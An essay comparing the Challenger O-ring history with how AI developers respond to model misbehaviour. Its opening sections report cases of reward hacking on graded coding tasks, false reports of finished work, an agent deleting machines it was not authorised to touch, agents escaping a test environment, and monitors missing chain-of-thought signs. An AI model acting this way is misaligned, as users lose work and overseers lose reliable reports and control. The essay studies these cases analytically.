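# Normalization of deviance and the tolerance of odd AI model misbehaviour

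## The comparison with Challenger and the AI behaviour it concerns

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. It describes the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standard because earlier ones did no visible harm. In the years before the accident, hot gas had repeatedly burned the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The seals held and NASA kept flying, until a seal failed on 28 January 1986 and seven astronauts died.

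Since 2025 several writers have asked whether the companies that build AI are repeating the pattern that led to the Challenger disaster. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its programming tasks at a higher rate than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The cheating harmed no one. Whether it is comparable to a damaged seal that held depends on what the model did, and even more on what OpenAI did about it.

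### How a language model acquires its habits

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and returns a continuation. Developers first adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting the next fragment in an enormous body of writing. For GPT-5.6, that writing came from the public internet, partner organisations, users, trainers and researchers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The network can then continue almost any text in almost any voice. Further training on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers narrows this range to something like a helpful assistant.

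A model's persona is the character it shows, shaped by its training and by the written instructions that a developer puts before each conversation. Nobody specifies every trait, so a persona can turn out wordier, more eager or more flattering than its makers wanted. A developer can therefore attribute a piece of misbehaviour to the persona and see no wider danger in it (the quirk explanation).

Cheating has more to do with another stage, reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A program scores the model's attempts at a task, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how this works for programming. The model gets a snapshot of a software project and a description of a fault, and it earns the reward if its repair passes a set of tests it cannot see. The method scales well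 because no person has to judge the result, but the tests only approximate the goal. A model can pass by repairing the fault, tampering with the tests, or finding the real repair in the project's stored history, and training reinforces all three. In experiments that IBM Research described in *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models found some exploits by chance, received a reward, and then used them more and more.

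OpenAI also trains its reasoning models to produce a chain of thought, a long text in which the model works through a problem before answering. Developers search this text for signs of misconduct, mostly with the help of other models.

On its own, a language model only produces text. To make it do things, engineers wrap it in ordinary software that Gui calls the harness. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with, say, a command to run; the harness runs it, adds the output to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. A model running in this loop is an agent. The harness also sets the agent's permissions, so the same misstep can be harmless in a sealed container and harmful on an engineer's own computer, where the agent can reach passwords and other projects.

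Evaluations test a model under chosen conditions. Some measure ability and others measure conduct, though the two are hard to separate. METR's best-known evaluation estimates the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the model's cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

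OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, its report on the model's tests, risks and known misbehaviour at release, includes a test of misbehaviour in programming work. OpenAI took records of sessions inside the company, had the new model continue each one from some point, and had a monitor grade what it did on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is conduct that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". GPT-5.6 Sol reached it more often than its predecessor GPT-5.5, though OpenAI called the absolute rates low. In *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the magazine Transformer read the rate from OpenAI's chart as about 1 in 400 coding tasks. However, the monitor graded the last turn of each simulated continuation, so the figure is not a share of finished jobs. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff.

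### Three kinds of misbehaviour

Reward hacking is scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing what was intended. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* describes an early case from 2016, in which an OpenAI model learning a boat-racing game found that it could collect more points by circling the same targets than by finishing the race. Recent cases look more deliberate. In 2025, METR tested OpenAI's model o3 before release on a task that asked for faster code for a graphics chip. The scoring program ran a reference solution and o3's solution, checked that the outputs matched, and scored o3 by the time taken. In one attempt, o3 wrote code that copied the reference output, with a comment that referred to a "cheating route". After more rounds, it tampered with the time measurement so that it could record any speed. The 2025 forum post *Reward hacking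 is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reproduces METR's account, along with its estimate that o3 tried some form of reward hacking in between 1% and 2% of its attempts across two sets of tasks.

Newer models still do this. Gui gave nine of them 20 hard repair tasks, three runs each, in a sealed environment from which he had removed every trace of the answer. Nearly every model still searched for it, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui interprets this as a shortcut the models learned in training environments that leaked answers. Some of the searches he counts, such as listing the installed software, are things an honest engineer might also do, so telling the two apart requires reading the record to see what the model was looking for.

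Deception in evaluations means that a model gives its testers a false picture of what it did, can do or would do. In one of OpenAI's 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's tools were unavailable. In cases that OpenAI reviewed, the model noted the failure in its chain of thought and sometimes planned to disclose it, yet its final answer could present unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the chain of thought missed these cases. In a cruder example, METR asked o1-preview, a 2024 model, to make a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on new data) run faster. After several failures, o1-preview rewrote the script to copy the reference model and add random noise to the weights, so that it would look as if training had taken place.

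That last case is also reward hacking, and the two often occur together. "Deception" here means giving a false picture, whatever the motive. One commenter on the forum post said that current models are probably not deliberately dishonest, since they would likely admit to the hack if pressed. Similar behaviour also occurs outside tests. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* lists everyday faults that include overselling work, failing to mention problems, and claiming to have finished when the job is plainly incomplete.

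Unrequested agent actions are steps that an agent takes beyond what its user asked for or allowed. In one case from internal use, described in OpenAI's system card, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the agent could not find those names where it looked, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected. The agent had no grader to fool, and OpenAI attributes most such conduct to over-eagerness and to a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything as allowed unless it is explicitly and unambiguously forbidden.

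### Whose deviance?

Talk of "deviance" in AI runs together three different things.

The model's conduct can deviate from what its makers intended, as in all the examples above. The developer can also deviate from what it said it would do about such conduct, and users' trust can deviate from what the output deserves, as when a firm stops checking an agent's work because the work has usually been fine.

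Applied to AI, Vaughan's concept is about how a developer responds to misbehaviour. The burned O-ring was an anomaly, a piece of hardware behaving as its makers had not intended, and NASA normalized it by coming to accept it. Likewise, a model that cheats more than the last one does not prove that its developer has normalized anything, however bad the cheating is. The developer might find the cheating, hold back the release and change the training, as it had promised. Conversely, a developer could be loosening its rules even if its model is fairly well behaved.

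GPT-5.6 Sol shows why it is important to distinguish misbehaviour from the developer's response to it. The cheating is not in dispute, but OpenAI's response is. OpenAI published the examples, called reducing such behaviour a major focus of its research, and advised users to supervise the agent on long tasks. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared overt misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also catch worse tendencies. It added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less overt misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. Transformer was less reassured, and pointed out that the selling point of a capable agent is that users don't have to supervise it. Both comments are fair, but neither settles whether normalization took place. That depends on what standard OpenAI had set beforehand for this kind of misbehaviour,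 and whether it kept to it.

Users' trust is harder to classify. A hospital or bank that requires a person to review every AI output, then lets the rule lapse because nothing has gone wrong, fits Vaughan's definition well. But the hospital or bank is then the organisation that has drifted, and its lapse is little evidence about the laboratory that built the model.

### From software companies to AI laboratories

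Before the concept was applied to AI, the programmer Dan Luu applied it to software companies in *Normalization of deviance*, remarking that he had never seen the term used about software. The essay was out by 31 December 2015, when the blog Boing Boing summarised it in *Normalizing deviance* (2015). Luu drew on a paper by John Banja on healthcare, where, for example, staff had set the alarms in an operating theatre to stay silent indefinitely, and a patient left without oxygen later died. Luu found the same habits in software companies. Engineers ignore alerts because there are too many of them. One team was fixing a slow service that was hurting customers, so it skipped the rule of releasing changes in stages, and the fix caused a global outage. Many companies use a tool that reruns an unreliable test several times and reports a pass if any run passes. When Luu asked colleagues what the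 tool did, they guessed that it reported a failure if any run failed.

He explains well how such habits survive the arrival of new people. A newcomer is appalled, and the old hands agree that the habit is concerning but do nothing about it. By the time the next newcomer arrives, the first has come to accept the habit and explains that everybody is already concerned.

All of the deviance in Luu's essay is human. The software does what people wrote, and the fault lies in how they test, release and monitor it. Some of his cases also stretch Vaughan's term. A team that went for months without version control, the standard way of tracking changes to code, fell short of good practice elsewhere, but it had never adopted that practice and so had not slipped from its own standard. The rerun test is closest to the present question, because there a company has changed what counts as passing. Even so,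 no one in the essay is excusing machine behaviour that its makers did not intend.

Ten years later the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term to AI, in an essay that Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quoted and endorsed on 10 December 2025. Rehberger warns that companies let the output of language models trigger consequential actions, even though that output is probabilistic and least dependable when an attacker is involved. An attacker can, for instance, use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or message that the model will read. Most of the time it goes well, so companies lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger argues that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Simon Willison, a programmer who had the same worry, wondered whether anyone would care about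 prompt injection before it caused headline-grabbing economic harm.

This argument is close in structure to Vaughan's, since in both, people mistake luck for evidence of safety. But Rehberger describes a known weakness of all language models, and how vendors who build products on these models gradually stop allowing for it. Some of these vendors are also AI developers, so this overlaps with the tolerance of odd model misbehaviour. Rehberger's argument would not cover, however, a developer that completely distrusts its model's output and checks every line, but still dismisses the discovery that the model cheats in tests.

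In September 2026, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI laboratories, as organisations, share the conditions that preceded *Challenger* and other disasters. To their knowledge, the paper is the first sustained application of Vaughan's literature to frontier AI development. With the word "sustained", the claim is plausible, given what Luu and Rehberger were writing about. By then the premise of no visible harm had weakened, and Barkett and colleagues could cite OpenAI's own report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They also recommend that laboratories investigate anomalous model behaviour systematically instead of absorbing it into an existing category of risk. This recommendation concerns the developer's response to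 anomalies, in Vaughan's sense. Their evidence is mostly institutional, covering competition, reporting lines and weak outside oversight. They do not follow one kind of misbehaviour across model releases, as Vaughan followed the O-rings from flight to flight.

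## How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Morton Thiokol, a contractor with a plant in Utah, built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each booster's motor consisted of four steel cases, which workers stacked at the launch site. At the "field joints" between cases, a tongue on one case slotted into a groove on the next, and two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, ran round the joint one behind the other. Putty on the inside shielded the rings from the burning fuel. Thiokol's engineers expected the pressure of ignition to push the putty outwards, compress the air in front of it and press the primary ring into the gap. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring would seal the joint. Another pair of rings closed the joint at the nozzle.

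The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them. NASA also required the shuttle's systems to be "fail-safe", able to suffer a failure and still end the mission safely, so the standard for the rings included a working backup if one failed.

### Early tests and early damage, 1977 to 1983

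In 1977, Thiokol pumped water into a motor case at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The steel held, but the two sides of the joint bent apart by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol had calculated that they would press together. Thiokol's engineers did not think this "joint rotation" would cause significant problems, and scheduled no further tests of it. Marshall's engineers thought it would. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. In 1978 and 1979 he drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, the first of which warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

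A review panel raised the joint again in 1980 and asked for full-scale tests, including firings with the propellant at 40 to 90°F. NASA answered that its existing and planned tests, with larger rings and thicker shims (metal strips that tighten the joint), were enough. That November it listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", which meant that a total failure could destroy the vehicle but that the joint had a backup. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would still seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum.

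The first O-ring damage in flight came in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. Hot gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion of a field joint's primary ring that NASA found on any recovered booster. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody mentioned it at the readiness review for the next flight. Thiokol blamed blow holes, small channels in the putty through which a jet of hot gas could reach one spot on the rubber.

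In 1982, further tests persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring, and in December they removed the R from the joint's criticality rating. The joint now officially had no dependable backup, which breached the fail-safe rule. NASA waived the rule for the joint on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two shuttle officials told investigators that NASA approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. The official who signed it denied that the waiver was connected to the flight.

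Few people changed their beliefs about the joint when its label changed from 1R in December 1982. Managers at Marshall told the Commission that they had still expected the secondary ring to work except when the parts fit together unusually badly. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying on a single ring, said he had thought the joint "was already 1R". Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still called it 1R long after the change.

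### The five-step sequence

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), Vaughan reconstructed these decisions and found that the same five steps recurred. All five occurred in the case of flight 41-B, which flew in February 1984.

1. A sign of danger appears. Inspectors found erosion on the primary ring of one field joint and one nozzle joint.
2. An official act acknowledges the danger. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall opened a record to track it.
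3. Engineers review the evidence. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure.
4. An official act accepts the risk. On 30 March, NASA headquarters agreed to fly the next mission while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".
5. The shuttle flies. Mission 41-C went up on 6 April and came back with an eroded nozzle ring and heat on a field-joint ring, which started the sequence again.

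Reviewers stopped comparing new damage with the original design and instead compared it with what the previous review had accepted. People in the programme therefore made a series of small judgments, and nobody had to decide all at once whether a ring that should never burn could safely lose a third of its thickness.

Mission 51-C, launched in January 1985 with its joints at 53°F (12°C), was the coldest launch up to that point. Soot got past the primary ring in a field joint on each booster, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made the leak more likely, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". Managers at Marshall received an 18-page analysis, but the version that reached headquarters was one page long and did not mention temperature. It called the risk acceptable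 because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and referred to the review for 41-C. NASA was thus justifying the risk with a decision made a year earlier and with redundancy it had formally stopped relying on in 1982.

Three months later, the O-ring damage on mission 51-B was worse. When Thiokol took a nozzle joint apart in June, it found that the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The secondary ring had eroded by 0.032 inches but held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, called the damage something "we certainly did not understand". He imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had either fixed the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row and again for *Challenger*.

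Mulloy's justification relied on the leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the rings before launch. At low pressure, putty could hide a ring that did not seal. Mulloy concluded that the ring on 51-B had been faulty all along and that a check at 100 pounds per square inch had missed it, so he required 200 on all later nozzle joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, objected that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle, it was suspect for the field joints too. Mulloy answered that the analysis assumed a ring that sealed, and this one never had. His explanation may well have been correct, but it let him keep the 0.090 figure despite a result of 0.171.

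Officials also described the margin generously. Mulloy told the Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, so the worst field-joint damage left a safety factor of two and a half. A member of the Commission's staff reminded him that earlier reviews had compared 0.090 with 0.095, which leaves about 5%. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, argued in his appendix to its report that erosion was a sign the design was not working, because nobody had designed the rings to erode. A calculation of how much more rubber could burn, he wrote, was not a safety factor.

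### Three causes

Vaughan attributes this pattern to three causes acting together. One is the culture of the work group, the engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol who dealt with the joint. They argued constantly. Ray and Thiokol never agreed on how far the joint opened, and the "referee" test that would have settled the matter was unfinished when *Challenger* flew. But they agreed that blow holes caused the damage, that it could not go beyond a certain point, and that a second ring backed up the first. In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle, although NASA treated it as operational, and that many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. People who saw anomalies all the time did not see one more as a warning.

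Another cause is what Vaughan calls the culture of production, the schedule and budget pressures that everybody took for granted. Cost had been the main concern when NASA chose Thiokol in 1973, and NASA hoped to use each motor case up to 20 times. By 1985 the accepted approach to the rings was to keep flying while looking for a better design. In August, Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that the field joint lacked a good secondary seal, that this was "most critical", and that it was safe to continue flying. That month the Thiokol engineer Arnold Thompson asked for thicker shims and a fatter ring, in a memo that the Online Ethics Center reproduces. He noted that some long-term solutions would take several years. No one in these papers proposes to stop flying for that long. Vaughan argues that no one had to weigh the schedule against the crew's lives, because the schedule had already limited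 which proposals seemed reasonable.

The remaining cause is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which division of labour and reporting lines keep warnings from decision-makers without anyone hiding them. A summary by the US health-research agency AHRQ speaks of "a tendency toward secrecy within silos", which sounds more like concealment than Vaughan intends. For example, managers at every level shortened their briefings, usually by cutting what they regarded as settled, and a single page went to headquarters in February 1985. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, described another example in testimony to the Presidential Commission. Marshall had not classified erosion as an anomaly, so it did not log it in the system that would have reported it to his office. Money for new test casings went directly between Marshall and headquarters, so he did not learn of the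 problem from the budget either.

The tracking system failed again just before the accident. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, though it was still working on a repair. The Thiokol engineer Brian Russell told the Commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." Someone at Marshall wanted old problems closed. On 23 January 1986, staff marked the problem as closed, by mistake according to Mulloy, so no one raised the launch constraint at *Challenger*'s review.

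Structural secrecy explains only part of this, however. NASA required its staff to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, but Marshall did not do so. The Presidential Commission saw this as a "propensity of management at Marshall" to contain serious problems and solve them internally. Headquarters did receive the August 1985 briefing, which the Commission judged detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Structural secrecy therefore explains Aldrich's lack of knowledge much better than it explains how headquarters responded to what it had been told.

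### Why the warnings did not look like warnings

After the accident, the O-ring history reads as one long alarm. Vaughan argues that at the time the signs were mixed, weak or routine.

The warning signs were mixed because O-ring damage appeared on some flights and not others. After the erosion of 1981, no one found damage to a recovered field joint until 1984. The two flights after 41-D had no damage, and neither did a flight in October 1985, though other flights that year did. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that fixes also often seemed to have worked because the shuttle kept returning.

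There was only weak evidence that cold was a factor. Before *Challenger*, only one flight had launched with its joints as cold as 53°F, and Thiokol described the weather before it as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so such a cold spell seemed unlikely to recur soon. In early 1985 Thiokol tested the rubber by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then separating them at about the speed at which the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when Thiokol stopped the test. A joint has to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. But the test measured the ring's ability to follow the metal, which mattered most for the secondary ring, and the group still expected the primary ring to seal first. Thiokol's presentation to Marshall that September did not mention temperature.

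By then erosion was also routine. Eight of the nine missions of 1985 had some damage to a field or nozzle ring. NASA and Thiokol had a reason to expect more damage, since they knew that a leak check at higher pressure blew more holes in the putty. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. NASA and Thiokol accepted the rising damage as a side effect of checking that the rings sealed.

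### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard a forecast of 18°F overnight. Later forecasts predicted about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, asked for a teleconference and told his colleagues that the launch temperature should be an engineering decision. The main discussion began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, among groups in Utah, at Marshall and at Kennedy.

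Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's specialist on the seals, argued that a cold ring would be harder and slower to move into the gap. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring moved too slowly, the joint would open too far for the secondary ring to seal it. His main evidence was the coal-black grease he had seen between the rings from flight 51-C. NASA asked him to quantify the concern, and he could not. Someone pointed out that 61-A had also leaked soot in October 1985, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that 51-C, the colder flight, had leaked much more, but both sides were now comparing one damaged flight with another.

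Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature of any previous flight. This limit was a weak point in the case because it was only the lowest temperature NASA had tried, and the O-rings had been damaged on that flight, 51-C. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might then have to wait until April. NASA officials later said that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

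The link between cold and O-ring damage would have been clearer if managers had considered every flight. They looked only at damaged flights, which were spread across temperatures from 53 to 75°F. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged ones. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had field-joint damage, but only three of the 19 at 66°F or above did, excluding one flight whose boosters sank. Passages of the Commission's report printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986) use air temperature and show a similar split, with damage on four of 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every launch below that.

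How clear this pattern is depends on which joints one counts. Adding the nozzle damage from the Commission's own table gives the following.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights with field- or nozzle-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 66°F or above | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |

Seven of 23 flights had field-joint damage, including the four coldest. If temperature made no difference, the probability that all four would be among the seven was 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%. With the nozzle joints included, 14 of 23 flights had damage, and the same calculation gives about 11%. The stronger leak check could also have caused the pattern, since all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it on the field joints. But among the 15 flights that had it, six had field-joint damage, including the four coldest, which would happen by chance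 about 1% of the time. The evidence was therefore available to anyone who separated the two kinds of joint and counted the flights without damage, but nobody on either side of the call did so. Thiokol's engineers had only a few hours to make their charts, but they and NASA had had a year since 51-C to do the analysis.

After Lund's recommendation, Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson repeated their objections until each stopped because no one was listening. The senior manager, Jerald Mason, then said that they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching before or after it. When the call resumed at about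 11 p.m., Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch, on the grounds that the temperature evidence was inconclusive and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke.

In all earlier reviews, Thiokol had to prove that its motor was ready to fly. Lund later told the Presidential Commission that this changed that night, when "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He realised only days after the meeting that the roles had switched. The engineers could not have met the new burden of proof. As Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly, five of the joints held even on *Challenger*'s last flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

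McDonald kept arguing at Kennedy, and had a stronger argument than the 53°F rule. He understood that the motor was qualified only for 40 to 90°F, and could not see how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below 40. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, since such a large mass of propellant would barely cool in several hours at 100 below zero. NASA had set this limit in advance, and the dispute was over whether to read it in a way that would make it almost impossible to violate.

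At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and his superior called Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his own level because no launch rule covered joint temperature. Aldrich later testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director, the director of Kennedy and the head of shuttle flight at headquarters.

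*Challenger* lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. The Commission put the temperature of its joints at 31°F. Thiokol later calculated 16°F for the aft joint, according to the U.S. House of Representatives (1986). The seals failed in the joint between the right-hand motor's two lower segments.

### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

The best-known rival to Vaughan's account holds that managers under pressure to launch understood the danger, weighed it against the consequences of delay and overrode their engineers. Vaughan calls such managers amoral calculators. The Commission's report supports this reading in places, most strongly where it finds that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have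 known, that the joints were hazardous. Another explanation, dominant until 1996 according to Astronomy magazine, was groupthink, the tendency of a close group to put harmony ahead of doubt.

Vaughan began by looking for misconduct. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that examining what she came to call "alleged" rule violations led her back into the history of the decisions. She found that the waivers were a regular procedure and that engineers as well as managers had signed the findings that it was safe to fly. She concluded, as Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarises it, that no one broke rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. The loss of a shuttle would also cost NASA and Thiokol far more than a day's delay, so a cold calculation by someone who believed the danger was high would have favoured waiting.

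"No rules were broken" is too strong for the whole history, given that Marshall failed to report the launch constraint as NASA required. It is easier to defend for the last night, when there was no launch rule on joint temperature to break. (McDonald would have disputed even that, because of the 40°F limit.)

The protests are harder to explain if the work group had come to see erosion as normal, because some of its members saw clearly that it was not. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Lund that the position of flying "without fear of failure" had been a mistake, and warned that a repeat of the 51-B damage in a field joint could end in "loss of human life". Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report that October with "HELP!" and later told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. Asked whether he had voiced this, he said, "Unfortunately,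 not to the right people."

Vaughan replies that the engineers objected to the cold launch largely from inside the shared view. Boisjoly testified that bench tests had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", and by normal he meant within the range of past flights. On 27 January he argued that this launch lay outside that range. He lacked the numbers expected in NASA's engineering culture, and he accepted that managers had the right to decide. Just before the private break, even McDonald asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring was in position to seal, and Hardy took this as support for launching. I think Vaughan's account fits the engineers' behaviour that night better than it fits Boisjoly's July memo, which rejected the accepted position for ordinary launches too.

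Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*, a study of disasters in complex technologies, made a different objection in that book's 1999 edition. He thought Vaughan had mistaken power for culture. In his view, people with authority wanted to launch and used that authority against people without it, and calling this culture makes it sound as though no one was responsible. His best evidence is the private meeting in Utah, where four managers with a displeased customer reversed their engineers' advice without polling them.

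Vaughan does think power played a role, but earlier and higher up. In the same interview, she spoke of outside pressures that "trickle down through the organisation in very subtle and insidious ways". On this view, those who set the budgets and the flight schedule made the decisive use of power, and by January 1986 the result seemed like common sense to the managers on the call. When she later drew lessons for wildland firefighting, she listed decisions by top administrators first.

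That answers Perrow for the years up to 1984, when Thiokol's engineers were often less worried about the joint than Marshall's and no one had to silence them. It answers him less well for the half-hour in which Lund switched from judging the launch as an engineer to judging it as a manager. Lund had received Boisjoly's warning about loss of life six months before, and he had just recommended against the launch himself.

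## Telling drift from justified learning

Engineers who set a standard before anyone has used a machine are partly guessing. They often make it stricter than safety requires because they know so little, and experience can give them good reason to relax it. A team that never relaxed a limit after good results would be ignoring its own tests.

The hardest problem with Vaughan's concept is that organisations relax standards for good reasons through the same five steps she found at NASA. A conscientious organisation should follow these steps when a machine surprises it. One that refused on principle to accept anomalies could not have flown the shuttle.

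The word "deviance" also suggests that the original rule was right, but rules are often too simple or badly chosen. Suppose a short-staffed hospital lets its doctors leave some fields of a form blank so that they can see every patient. This departure from the hospital's standard may be the right choice, or it may lose information that later matters to a patient, and nobody could tell which from the forms alone.

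Hindsight makes drift and justified learning even harder to separate. Sandman (2014), a risk communication specialist, gives the example of a storage tank that explodes. Investigators look for earlier near misses at that tank and almost always find some, but nobody has catalogued the near misses at tanks that did not explode. If those tanks had just as many, the near misses were no reason to worry about this one. Studies of organisations have the same weakness, because nobody investigates an organisation that relaxed a limit and was right. Barkett and colleagues concede that the disasters they studied show how normalization works but not how often it ends in failure, and that the public record of AI laboratories fits learning as well as it fits normalization.

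Drift is the loosening of a standard without new evidence about safety that justifies it. If the organisation had such evidence when it made the change, the change was justified learning. Under this definition, the outcome does not show which of the two occurred, because an organisation can relax a limit for good reasons and still have an accident, or relax it for no good reason and avoid one for years. Telling them apart therefore depends largely on how much evidence a run of successes provides.

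### What 24 safe flights prove

The shuttle flew 24 times before *Challenger*'s last mission and came back every time. Suppose that every flight had the same unknown probability p of ending in the loss of the vehicle, and that the flights were independent of one another. The probability of 24 safe returns in a row is then (1 − p)^24. If p were 20%, such a run would happen only about once in 200 tries, so 20% is hard to believe. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the run would have had a 5% chance:

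(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%

The flight record is therefore strong evidence against a crash rate higher than one in every eight or nine flights, but it is quite compatible with a rate of one in 20.

An upper bound is pessimistic. For a single best estimate of the probability of failure, one can use Laplace's rule of succession, (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). The rule assumes that every failure probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first trial. With no losses in 24 flights, it gives 1/26, or about 3.8%.

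Before the first flight, Laplace's rule gives a probability of failure of one half, although nobody thought the vehicle was that likely to fail. Someone who knows a lot about rockets can reasonably start much lower, but then the low estimate comes mostly from that knowledge, and the 24 flights have added little to it.

Feynman's appendix to the Presidential Commission's report contains a good test of this. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Both groups should have expected roughly the record they saw, so it gave little reason to switch from one estimate to the other. It would have taken 299 safe flights in a row to bring the 95% upper bound on the chance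 of loss down to 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to bring it down to 1 in 100,000.

Each safe flight is some evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as such evidence. But the evidence is weak. Laplace's estimate of the chance that the next flight fails drops only from 1/25 to 1/26 after the twenty-fourth safe flight, and it is a mistake to take much more comfort from that flight than this small drop justifies.

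### When the flights are not alike

Both formulas assume that all flights carry the same risk. To estimate the risk of the next flight, an engineer has to decide which earlier flights resemble it, and that choice changes the estimate a great deal. The table below applies the formulas to narrower groups of shuttle flights, using the Presidential Commission's figures for damage and joint temperature.

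| Flights that count as similar | Safe flights | 95% upper bound on loss rate | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flights | 24 | 11.7% | 3.8% |
| Flights with field-joint damage | 7 | 35% | 11% |
| Flights with joints at 63°F or below | 4 | 53% | 17% |
| Flights with joints near 31°F | 0 | none | 50% |

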